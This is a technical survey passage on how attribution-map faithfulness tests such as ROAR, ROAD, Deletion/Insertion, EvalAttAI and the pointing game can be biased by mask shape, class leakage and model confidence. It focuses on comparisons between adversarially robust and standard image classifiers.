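Song, Cha and Seo show in the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR also favours maps whose high-scoring pixels form large patches. Seo also co-wrote the 2019 comparison with Kim.

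Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a basic result about mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $X$ be an image, $A$ its attribution map, and $Z$ the model and attribution method that produced the map. Suppose someone turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde A$ by a fixed rule, such as blurring, without consulting the image, the label or the model. Then

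$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X).$$

For any given image, the processed map cannot contain more information about the model than the original map did. The ROAR score depends instead on $I(X';Y)$, the information that the masked image $X'$ still contains about the label $Y$. Processing could lower both quantities, which would improve the ROAR score while removing information about the model.

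They prove that this can happen with an image of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, whose label equals the first pixel. One model's map is $(2, 1)$, which ranks the first pixel higher, and another model's map is $(1, 2)$. The experimenter deletes the top-ranked pixel and retrains. Accuracy is 50 per cent with the first map, because the pixel that determines the label is gone, and 100 per cent with the second. Replacing every map $(A_1, A_2)$ with $(A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon)$, for a small $\varepsilon$, turns both maps into $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$, so the maps no longer distinguish the two models. The experimenter then deletes the first pixel in both cases, and accuracy is 50 per cent, the best possible ROAR result.

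The example shows that a better score does not guarantee a more informative map, but its processing rule succeeds only because it happens to favour the right pixel. The inequality does not rule out processing that makes a map more faithful. If a method ranks all the pixels in reverse order, reversing the ranking corrects the map without adding any information about the model. Blurring a noisy map could also bring it closer to the truth.

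Comparing two random rankings is more convincing, because neither contains information about a model. On CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
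| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The rectangle is a far better explanation than the scattered pixels by the usual reading of ROAR. The gap is 57 points at 90 per cent removal. On Birdsnap, a different set of bird photographs, the best attribution method in the study by Hooker and colleagues beat random pixels by only 26 points. A network can work out a missing pixel from its neighbours because they tend to have similar values, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head from the sky.

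Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps from ordinary ResNets. They used either a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel or a filter that replaces each score with the highest in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Three datasets, nine kinds of map and three fractions of deleted pixels gave 81 comparisons for each filter. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and the maximum filter improved it in 74, though some of the improvements were small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200 and inconsistent for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

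They also measured the total variation of the masks, which is low if the deleted pixels form a few compact patches and high if they are scattered. A linear fit of retrained accuracy to total variation explained between 82 and 95 per cent of the variance across attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the fraction deleted. Most of the difference in ROAR scores between methods in these experiments could therefore have been predicted from the shape of the masks. This correlation doesn't prove that shape caused the differences, since a better method might also produce smoother maps.

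### The mask can give away the class

Deleting pixels can also add information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A faithful map marks the object, so ROAR paints over it with a constant colour. The network retrained on these images can then use the position of the painted area to classify them. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score.

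They separate this effect from the one ROAR is meant to measure with an identity. If $x'$ is the masked image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

$I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. $I(C;M)$ is the class information in the mask's shape. $I(C;M \mid x')$ is the class information the mask adds beyond what is in the masked image. If the deleted pixels have a recognisable colour, the masked image reveals the whole mask, so this last term is zero and nothing offsets the class information leaked by the mask's shape.

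Masks alone can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks as black-and-white patterns, with no pixel values from the images. When the masks came from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network identified the class almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is to fill each deleted pixel so that the network has trouble telling it from an original one. They set its value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

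$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x.$$

The four pixels above, below, left and right count twice as much as the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on one another and must be solved together. A little random noise then hides the exact averaging rule from the network.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by deleting the top-ranked pixels first, and again by deleting the bottom-ranked pixels first. When they filled the deleted pixels with a constant colour and retrained the classifier, the two rankings of methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filling also made the rankings with and without retraining agree, with correlations of 0.84 for deleting the top pixels first and 0.94 for deleting the bottom pixels first. They therefore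 dropped retraining and called the result ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one attribution method then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) finds that ROAD is no more consistent than simple baselines across a wider range of models and datasets. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's way of filling in pixels works only for images. ROAD also doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, the blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons and the maximum filter improved it in 76. A likely reason is that averaging neighbouring pixels restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly but leaves only a smear in place of a large patch.

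### Fine-tuning the original network

Cai and colleagues attribute ROAR's basic fault to the difference between what a model has learned and what the data contain. To do well under ROAR, a map must find every feature useful for the task, including features the model never used. KAR, which keeps the top-ranked pixels, tests only whether the map has found features that matter to the model's decisions.

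Hooker and colleagues dismissed KAR because it hardly distinguished between methods. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because some of the maps had signed scores and others had squared ones, which exaggerated the differences that ROAR found. In their own experiments, which treated all the maps alike, KAR separated the methods well.

Their fast test that retrains only the original network's final layer is called KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune the classification head). It stays closer to the model being explained, because the hidden layers still compute the same features. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores instead. The area between the two accuracy curves gives a score much like an average of DiffROAR over all fractions. These are the scores on the full ImageNet dataset for a ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a vision transformer:

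| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times Input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The case for the new test is partly circular. On small datasets, Cai and colleagues took the good scores of Integrated Gradients as a sign that the test works, because there are theoretical reasons to prefer that method. When Integrated Gradients did little better than a random ranking on Swin-T, they blamed the method, suggesting, for example, that contributions cancel along its path. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, both features get a score of zero although both affect the output. They may well be right about the method, but the test still needs a check that does not depend on which method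 should score best.

With KAFT-C, the hidden layers being tested would still be those of the robust model, which largely answers the objection that retraining tests a different network. Cai and colleagues did not try KAFT-C on adversarially trained models. The method also still builds its masks from the attribution maps, so it does not protect against the effects of mask shape.

### Mask shape and the advantage of robust models

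Adversarial training changes the shape of the maps, and therefore of the masks. Gradients are smoother after $\ell_2$ training than after $\ell_\infty$ training. Smooth masks have an advantage under ROAR but should have a disadvantage under KAR, because keeping a scattered tenth of the pixels usually reveals more of a photograph than keeping a compact tenth.

Mask shape alone could therefore explain why Kim and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ training did slightly better than $\ell_\infty$ training under ROAR but much worse under KAR. The pattern need not reflect a difference in faithfulness.

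The $\ell_\infty$ results are harder to attribute to scattered masks alone, which should have raised the maps' scores under KAR and lowered them under ROAR. The scores rose on both tests.

DiffROAR compares the top and bottom pixels of the same map, which removes part of the bias. A map made of random blobs scores zero on average, however smooth it is, because its top and bottom pixels form equally compact patches. The bias returns if the top pixels are scattered and the bottom ones are not. For example, a ranking of the pixels in each CUB-200 image could put a scattered tenth first and the tenth outside a large random rectangle last. This ranking would score about $62 - 5 = 57$ points on DiffROAR, based on the figures from Song and colleagues, although it doesn't depend on any model.

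That is an extreme case, but a sparse map could resemble it, with high scores along broken edges and scores near zero over whole regions. On SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, Shah and colleagues found that robust training mainly lowered the accuracy obtained from the bottom-ranked pixels. Compact regions at the bottom of the ranking would lower that accuracy, but so would a faithful map that ranks an empty background last.

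Class leakage also affects the tests differently. Under ROAR, it penalises a map that outlines the object, so it cannot explain why robust models did better there. Under KAR, and in the top-pixel half of DiffROAR, it favours such a map, because the outline of the remaining pixels can help the new network predict the class. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but leakage is still possible because a network can easily distinguish noise from a photograph.

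A fairly simple control would show how much of the robust models' advantage comes from mask shape. For each fraction of deleted pixels, the experimenter would blur the standard model's maps until their masks had the same total variation as the robust model's masks, and then repeat the retraining. If the blurred maps scored as well as the robust model's maps, adversarial training would have improved the score no more than blurring does. The advantage could still be real, because blurring might have made the standard maps more faithful by removing noise.

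A second baseline would help separate these possibilities. The experimenter could mask each image using the robust model's map of a different, randomly chosen image. The masks would keep their typical shape but would no longer depend on the image being masked, so any improvement over scattered random pixels would come from shape alone. The robust model's maps of the correct images would have to beat this baseline by more than the standard model's maps beat the equivalent baseline for that model.

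No published comparison seems to include the blurred maps. The closest is *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which adds a Gaussian blur after the first block of layers in adversarially trained networks. That blur acts on the network's internal features during training, so it changes the classifier as well as its maps, and the standard networks in the study have no blur.

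## Changing pixels without retraining

Some tests change an image's pixels and run the result through the original network. They therefore test the model that the attribution maps describe, whereas ROAR and DiffROAR train a new one. But the scores also depend on other properties of the model, such as its usual confidence and its sensitivity to missing pixels, and robust and standard models differ in both.

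### Deletion and Insertion

The two most common tests of this kind are Deletion and Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in their work on RISE. Both follow the probability that the model gives to one class, usually the one it predicts for the complete image:

1. Compute the attribution map and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. For Deletion, start with the complete image and replace the top-ranked pixels with a fill, such as grey, a few hundred at a time. For Insertion, start with an image that contains only the fill and restore the pixels in the same order.
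3. After each step, run the altered image through the model and record the probability of the class.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels changed, and compute the area under the curve.

If a map gives the highest ranks to the pixels that the model depends on, the probability should fall quickly under Deletion and rise quickly under Insertion. A good map has a small area under the Deletion curve and a large area under the Insertion curve. Each test takes 112 steps for a 224 by 224 pixel image if each step changes 448 pixels.

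### Unfamiliar images

Without retraining, the model may lose confidence only because the altered images look unfamiliar, which is the problem ROAR was designed to avoid. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured this unfamiliarity at each step by comparing the network's internal features for the altered image with those of its nearest neighbour among ordinary images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 80 per cent of the Insertion score came from steps with very unfamiliar images. For Deletion, 80 per cent came from steps at which the image was still fairly normal, because the curve is high only near the start, when few pixels are missing.

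Deletion has a different weakness, its sensitivity to the fill. When Picard and colleagues changed the fill, the Deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed considerably, while the Insertion ranking was much more stable. They attribute this stability to Insertion starting from a blank image, so that with any fill, the best map is the one that makes the image look normal again in the fewest steps.

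They also proved that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on how the test changes the pixels. If it sets them to zero, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and RISE give the best possible Deletion score. If it adds uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. Take the score $2x_1 + x_2$ at the image $(0.1, 1)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the score by 0.2, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 1, so $x_2$ should rank first. Adding noise with a mean of 0.5 changes the score by an average of 1 when applied to $x_1$ and 0.5 when applied to $x_2$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Both rankings describe the model correctly, the first for setting pixels to zero and the second for adding noise.

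None of the fills the researchers tried both removed information well and kept the images familiar to the network. For most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only the fill. The researchers proposed generating a fill for each network by optimising an image until the features in the last hidden layer are all close to zero. But in a comparison of robust and standard networks, each network would then get a different fill, which adds another difference between them.

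A map's texture also affects its scores. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a map improves its Insertion score and worsens its Deletion score. This is probably because deleting scattered pixels disrupts the whole picture, while restoring the same pixels on an empty background shows nothing recognisable. Gradient maps of robust models tend to be smoother than those of standard models. The largest comparison found that they do worse under Insertion and better under Deletion, the opposite of what their texture alone would suggest.

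### Twelve ImageNet networks

That comparison comes from *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), which tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet. Ten were a standard and an adversarially trained version of each of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both original and attacked images.

Nourelahi and colleagues used nine attribution methods. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which estimates each pixel's average contribution across many combinations of pixels) are gradient-based. CAM and Grad-CAM use the last convolutional layer. RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation alter the image and observe the output. They tuned the settings of this last group separately for each network.

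For each architecture, the main tests used 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust version classified correctly. This removes the difference in accuracy, but a large difference in confidence remains. The table gives each network's mean confidence in the correct class and its average scores across the eight methods that work with every architecture. Each cell shows the standard model first, then the robust one.

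| Architecture | Confidence | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.074 / 0.030 | 0.582 / 0.333 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.073 / 0.051 | 0.632 / 0.428 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.108 / 0.057 | 0.727 / 0.496 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.135 / 0.054 | 0.780 / 0.579 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.086 / 0.034 | 0.611 / 0.338 |

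In all five pairs, the robust model scores better on Deletion and the standard model scores better on Insertion. This held for all three groups of attribution methods. The pattern is suspicious because the two kinds of model had similar-looking CAM and Grad-CAM maps for most images, so the difference in scores probably comes from the models rather than the maps.

### Both scores follow confidence

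Nourelahi and colleagues suspected that the scores mainly reflected confidence. Across the ten standard and robust networks, they found a rank correlation of 0.88 between mean confidence and mean Deletion score. Across individual images, with all networks and attribution methods pooled, the correlation between confidence and Deletion score was 0.78. Sorting the networks in the table by confidence gives the same order as sorting them by Deletion score, except that the robust ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 change places.

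The Deletion and Insertion scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. A good map has a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score, so the correlation would be negative if the two tests agreed. The strong positive correlation means that maps that do well on one test usually do badly on the other. Both scores are areas under a curve of the same model's confidence, and a more confident model raises both curves.

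In one example from Nourelahi and colleagues, a standard and a robust GoogLeNet had similar CAM maps for a photograph of a pay phone. The robust model's map scored better on Deletion, but the standard model's map scored better on Insertion. They therefore advise against using either test to compare models with different confidence levels.

### Correcting the scores

An example with two imaginary models shows what a correction has to do. Their initial confidences are 0.89 and 0.56, the averages for the two ResNet-50s, but they otherwise respond to missing pixels in the same way. Under Deletion, confidence falls linearly, reaching zero once 24 per cent of the pixels are removed. Under Insertion, it rises linearly, reaching its initial value once 40 per cent are restored. As a share of initial confidence, the area under the curve is therefore 0.12 for Deletion and 0.80 for Insertion in both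 models. On the same scale, a random ranking in this example gives 0.45 on either test.

| Score | Standard model | Robust model | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.11 | 0.07 | Robust |
| Insertion | 0.71 | 0.45 | Standard |
| Random minus Deletion | 0.29 | 0.18 | Standard |
| Insertion minus random | 0.31 | 0.20 | Standard |
| Deletion divided by initial confidence | 0.12 | 0.12 | Tie |
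| Insertion divided by initial confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | Tie |
| Deletion divided by random | 0.27 | 0.27 | Tie |
| Insertion divided by random | 1.78 | 1.78 | Tie |

The maps are equally good, so the tests should result in a tie. The raw scores reproduce the disagreement between the two tests that Nourelahi and colleagues found. Subtracting the random score makes both tests give the same wrong result, because the gains are still proportional to confidence. Kim and colleagues could safely subtract it because their scores came from newly trained networks, regardless of which model had produced the maps. Here, dividing by either the initial confidence or the random score gives the correct tie.

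Real models also differ in how they respond to missing pixels, and then each correction can fail. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared a vision transformer with versions of it that had lost most of their weights to pruning. None of these models was adversarially trained, but the comparison raises the same problem. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights and finetuning the rest improved the Deletion score from 0.216 to 0.084, where lower is better. The score still improved after division by each image's initial confidence, from 0.265 to 0.131. But the pruned model lost confidence whichever pixels were missing, so the Deletion score of a random ranking also fell, from 0.394 to 0.093, and the maps' advantage over random shrank from 0.18 to 0.01.

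Dividing by the random score doesn't always work either. It gives an Insertion score of about 1.5 for the original transformer and 3.8 for the pruned one, but the pruned model's score is higher only because its random score is so close to zero.

Combining the two tests avoids some of these problems. Deleting a random 30 per cent of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as restoring a random 70 per cent. If both tests use the same fill, a random ranking therefore has the same expected area $R$ on both, as in Zhang's original model, where it was 0.394 each time. When the two gains over random are added, $R$ cancels:

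$$(\text{Insertion} - R) + (R - \text{Deletion}) = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}.$$

*Poly-CAM* (2022) uses this difference as a combined score for attribution methods. Dividing the difference by initial confidence also corrects for scale. For Zhang's transformer, the corrected score is about 0.49 before pruning and 0.46 after, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Nourelahi and colleagues used a grey fill for both tests, so the same correction applies to their averages. Each cell again shows the standard model first.

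| Architecture | Deletion / confidence | Insertion / confidence | (Insertion − Deletion) / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.094 / 0.073 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.74 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.094 / 0.104 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.121 / 0.102 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.78 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.150 / 0.082 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.80 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.099 / 0.083 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

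The contradiction almost disappears, because the robust models now lead on Insertion and the combined score in all five pairs, and on Deletion in four. This calculation is rough because it divides one average by another. The robust ResNet-50's confidence has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so dividing image by image could give somewhat different results. The scores are also averaged over eight attribution methods, so they don't show whether the gradient improves more than the others.

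The AdvProp networks can be compared with the standard ResNet-50 without correcting for confidence, because their mean confidences of 0.90 and 0.91 are almost the same as its 0.89. Their Insertion scores were 0.796 and 0.778, compared with 0.727 for the standard network. Their Deletion scores were slightly worse, at 0.121 and 0.112 compared with 0.108. The combined score therefore rises from 0.62 to about 0.67. Training on attacked images seems to bring a modest gain on these tests even when confidence is nearly the same.

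### Models that rely on fewer features

Even a fully corrected score can favour one model for a reason unrelated to the accuracy of its maps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four features:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

With every feature equal to 1, both outputs are 1, and the weights are perfect attributions. We remove the features one at a time, most important first, and average the drop in output over the four steps. For $f_1$, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For $f_2$, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. The second model scores better only because it relies mostly on one feature. Neither correction removes this difference, since both models start at 1 and a random order gives both an average of 0.625.

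This matters for robust models because adversarial training can concentrate a model's attributions on fewer pixels, as Chalasani and colleagues found. The corrected advantage in the last table could therefore mean that the robust models rely on fewer pixels, not that their maps are more accurate.

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score so that the worst possible order of removal gives 0 and the best gives 1. Perfect attributions then score 1 for both models. They tested this on 12 language models, whose best attainable scores varied widely. On one set of short reviews, the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which model ranked higher, but rarely changed the order of the attribution methods within a model.

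Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order, which is infeasible for thousands of pixels. A search that keeps only the $B$ best partial orders needs about $BN^2$ passes through the model, where $N$ is the number of features. For an image divided into 196 patches, with $B = 5$, that is about 190,000 passes. This would be practical for a small sample of images, but not if each pixel were a separate feature.

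### Small steps along the map

Nielsen and colleagues found a different form of the conflict between Deletion and Insertion. They ran both tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, recording accuracy instead of confidence and replacing up to 45 per cent of the pixels. With the standard network, Integrated Gradients ranked first of six methods under Deletion and last under Insertion, and the reverse was true of Grad-CAM. Differences in confidence between models can't explain this conflict, because it occurs within one model, but the effect of texture could contribute to it.

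They concluded that neither test is reliable and proposed a new one, EvalAttAI, which removes no pixels. It adds a scaled copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image $x_s$, and repeats the step:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

After each step, they measured the model's accuracy. The map that makes accuracy fall fastest counts as the most faithful, because it should change the important pixels most. As a baseline, they replaced the map with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 and divided every accuracy by the accuracy under this noise.

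The researchers compared a standard ResNet-18 with their noise-trained version of it and their Bayesian network. The Bayesian network treats its weights as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and passes both a mean and a measure of uncertainty from layer to layer. Besides CIFAR-10, the researchers used three sets of medical images for diagnosing colon, skin and blood disease. On the medical images, the noise-trained network was about as accurate as the standard one, but the Bayesian network was 8 or 9 percentage points less accurate on two of the three sets.

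Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat the random baseline. Robust models did better with some methods and worse with others. No model was best across all methods and datasets, although the Bayesian network had the most faithful maps with the plain gradient. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that robust networks may not be more explainable in general, despite their more plausible maps.

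One objection to EvalAttAI is that repeatedly adding a gradient map to an image closely resembles the loss-gradient attack used in adversarial training. (Adding the gradient of the correct class's logit would raise that logit, so the steep falls in accuracy suggest that the map was a loss gradient or had a similar effect.) A robust model is trained to resist such changes, so its accuracy should fall slowly even if its gradient is perfectly accurate.

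Dividing by the random baseline only partly resolves this objection. It corrects for resistance to random noise, which the noise-trained model learned, but resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attack. Suppose two linear classifiers are tested on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and every image is 0.5 away from the standard classifier's boundary and 2.5 away from the robust one's. A shift of length 1 along the loss gradient changes every prediction of the standard classifier and none of the robust one's. A random shift of length 1 moves an image only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.02, towards or away from the boundary, so both classifiers keep their full accuracy. Dividing by the baseline therefore leaves the standard classifier's accuracy at 0 and the robust one's at 1. EvalAttAI would rate the standard classifier's gradient as perfectly faithful and the robust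 one's as no better than noise, although both gradients are exact.

The magnitude of the map's values is also a problem, because the formula multiplies every map by the same $\varepsilon$. Robust training tends to shrink gradients, so the formula tends to change a robust model's images less than a standard model's.

A fairer test would measure how far an image has to move along the map before the prediction changes and divide that by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Both classifiers would then score 1, the best possible value. A map at 60 degrees to the correct direction would score 2 in either model. Without such a correction, EvalAttAI is biased against models that resist attacks. Its results are therefore weak evidence that robust training doesn't improve faithfulness, and they don't cover adversarial training.

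### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The comparisons of robust and standard models described so far used convolutional networks, and their results may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, none of them adversarially trained. Rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. One common score, the correlation between the attributions of removed pixels and the resulting drop in output, barely differed between methods.

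With transformers, an experimenter can remove part of an image more cleanly by blocking the model's attention to a patch instead of painting over it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared blocking attention with three fills on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives Deletion scores for a random ranking and three attribution methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention with gradients across the layers.

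| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, all three methods score almost the same as random, but with blocked attention, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176. The black fill was much darker than any value in the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think that such extreme values disrupt the model's predictions so much that the order of removal hardly matters. The same problem could distort a comparison of two models. If a fill disrupts the standard model's predictions much more than the robust model's, the robust model's maps will beat random by more, even if they are no more accurate.

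Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied under Deletion over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30 per cent of steps. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its Deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, so methods that can explain a single class have an advantage over those that can't. The study used only 116 test samples, and its model classified only 57 per cent of them correctly. The differences between the two leading methods are also too small to rank them with any certainty.

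Training for stability has produced the clearest gains on transformers. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to give consistent maps when an image is flipped or otherwise transformed. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Insertion improved from 0.450 to 0.684 for the smaller of two models and from 0.431 to 0.549 for the larger. Deletion improved from 0.136 to 0.052 and from 0.140 to 0.021, respectively. Higher confidence alone would have raised both scores, and greater fragility would have lowered both, so neither explains the result. But the maps also became more concentrated, and a model that relies on fewer patches can improve both scores without more accurate maps. The image transformations this training protects against also differ from adversarial attacks.

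A method closer to adversarial training adds noise to each image, then removes it with a diffusion model before the transformer classifies the image. Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called the result a faithful vision transformer. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments, which included masking 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels in order of relevance, and got broadly similar results. However, they objected to the name because the formal definition of "faithful" requires only stability, meaning that the top-ranked pixels and the prediction stay nearly the same when the image changes slightly.

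In adversarially trained vision-language models, part of the network is stable because it hardly responds to the image. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and two adversarially finetuned versions of it. In the first block of layers, the similarity between attention patterns for natural photographs and for a plain white image was 0.37 in the standard model, but 0.90 and 0.95 in the robust ones. The robust models' outputs still depend on the image through later layers, but an attribution map made from the first block alone would look almost the same for every image, so it would be very stable and yet explain almost nothing about any particular prediction.

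## The pointing game and other comparisons with human-drawn boxes

Many image datasets come with boxes that people have drawn around the objects. A quick way to test an attribution map is to check whether its highest scores fall inside the box. The test doesn't alter the image or run the model again, so unfamiliar images can't distort the result. But it assumes that the model classifies the image by the object and not the background.

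### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. The experimenter chooses a class that appears in the image, computes the attribution map for that class and finds the highest-scoring pixel. If the pixel lies on a labelled object of the class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for each class is

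$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the final score is the average over all classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object, because some of the maps they compared were only seven cells across.

Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a map can score well without any information about the model. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5 per cent, and the gradient of a GoogLeNet scored 79.3. On the more crowded photographs of COCO, the centre scored 27.7 per cent and the gradient 42.6. Zhang and colleagues also reported results for difficult images, where the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On the difficult VOC images, the centre scored 42.6 per cent and the gradient 61.4.

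### Overlap with the box

The pointing game uses only one pixel of the map. Weakly supervised localisation uses the map to draw a box, which it compares with the human one. The name refers to the classifier's training, which used class labels but no boxes. The usual procedure is:

1. Rescale the map so that its scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Keep the pixels that score above a threshold $\tau$, and draw the tightest box around the largest connected group of them.
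3. Divide the area that this box shares with the human-drawn box by the area of their union.
4. Count the map as correct if the result is at least 0.5.

Two boxes of the same size barely pass if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The rule is crude because, as *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out, overlaps of 1 per cent and 49.9 per cent both count as failures. On a dataset of bird photographs, one method passed for 92.14 per cent of the images, although its average overlap was 73.12 per cent.

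The threshold $\tau$ also affects the score. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that a fixed threshold can make one method look better than another when their maps are equally good, so they used the best threshold for each method. They also tested a Gaussian blob in the centre of the image, a map that ignores both the image and the model. It located 52.5 per cent of ImageNet objects correctly, compared with between 61.1 and 65.3 per cent on three networks for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The blob benefits from large objects as well as central ones, since even a box around the whole image counts as correct if the object's box fills at least half the image.

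The two tests can rank maps differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their attribution method, one of which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it. The subtracting version did best in the pointing game, but it failed to locate the object in 57.0 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 38.7 per cent for the plain version. It marks only the most distinctive part of an object, so it can point to the object without showing enough of it to draw a box around the whole.

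### Robust models gain on gradient-based maps

Nourelahi and colleagues ran both tests on the standard and robust ImageNet networks they had compared under Deletion and Insertion. To limit the advantage of large objects, they left out images whose box covered more than half the picture. They also left out images with more than one box. The table averages their scores over the five architectures.

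| Attribution method | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Box overlap, standard | Box overlap, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 72.5% | 84.2% | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.2% | 85.3% | 44.1% | 45.8% |
| SHAP | 78.6% | 85.2% | 39.3% | 45.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.2% | 85.5% | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| RISE | 91.8% | 91.1% | 50.9% | 62.6% |
| LIME | 79.5% | 76.5% | 45.9% | 45.1% |
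| Extremal Perturbation | 90.8% | 88.6% | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8% | 67.5% | 33.8% | 29.4% |

The robust models scored significantly higher on both tests for the three gradient-based methods at the top of the table (p below 0.003). Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference for the CAM-based methods, or for the four perturbation methods as a group.

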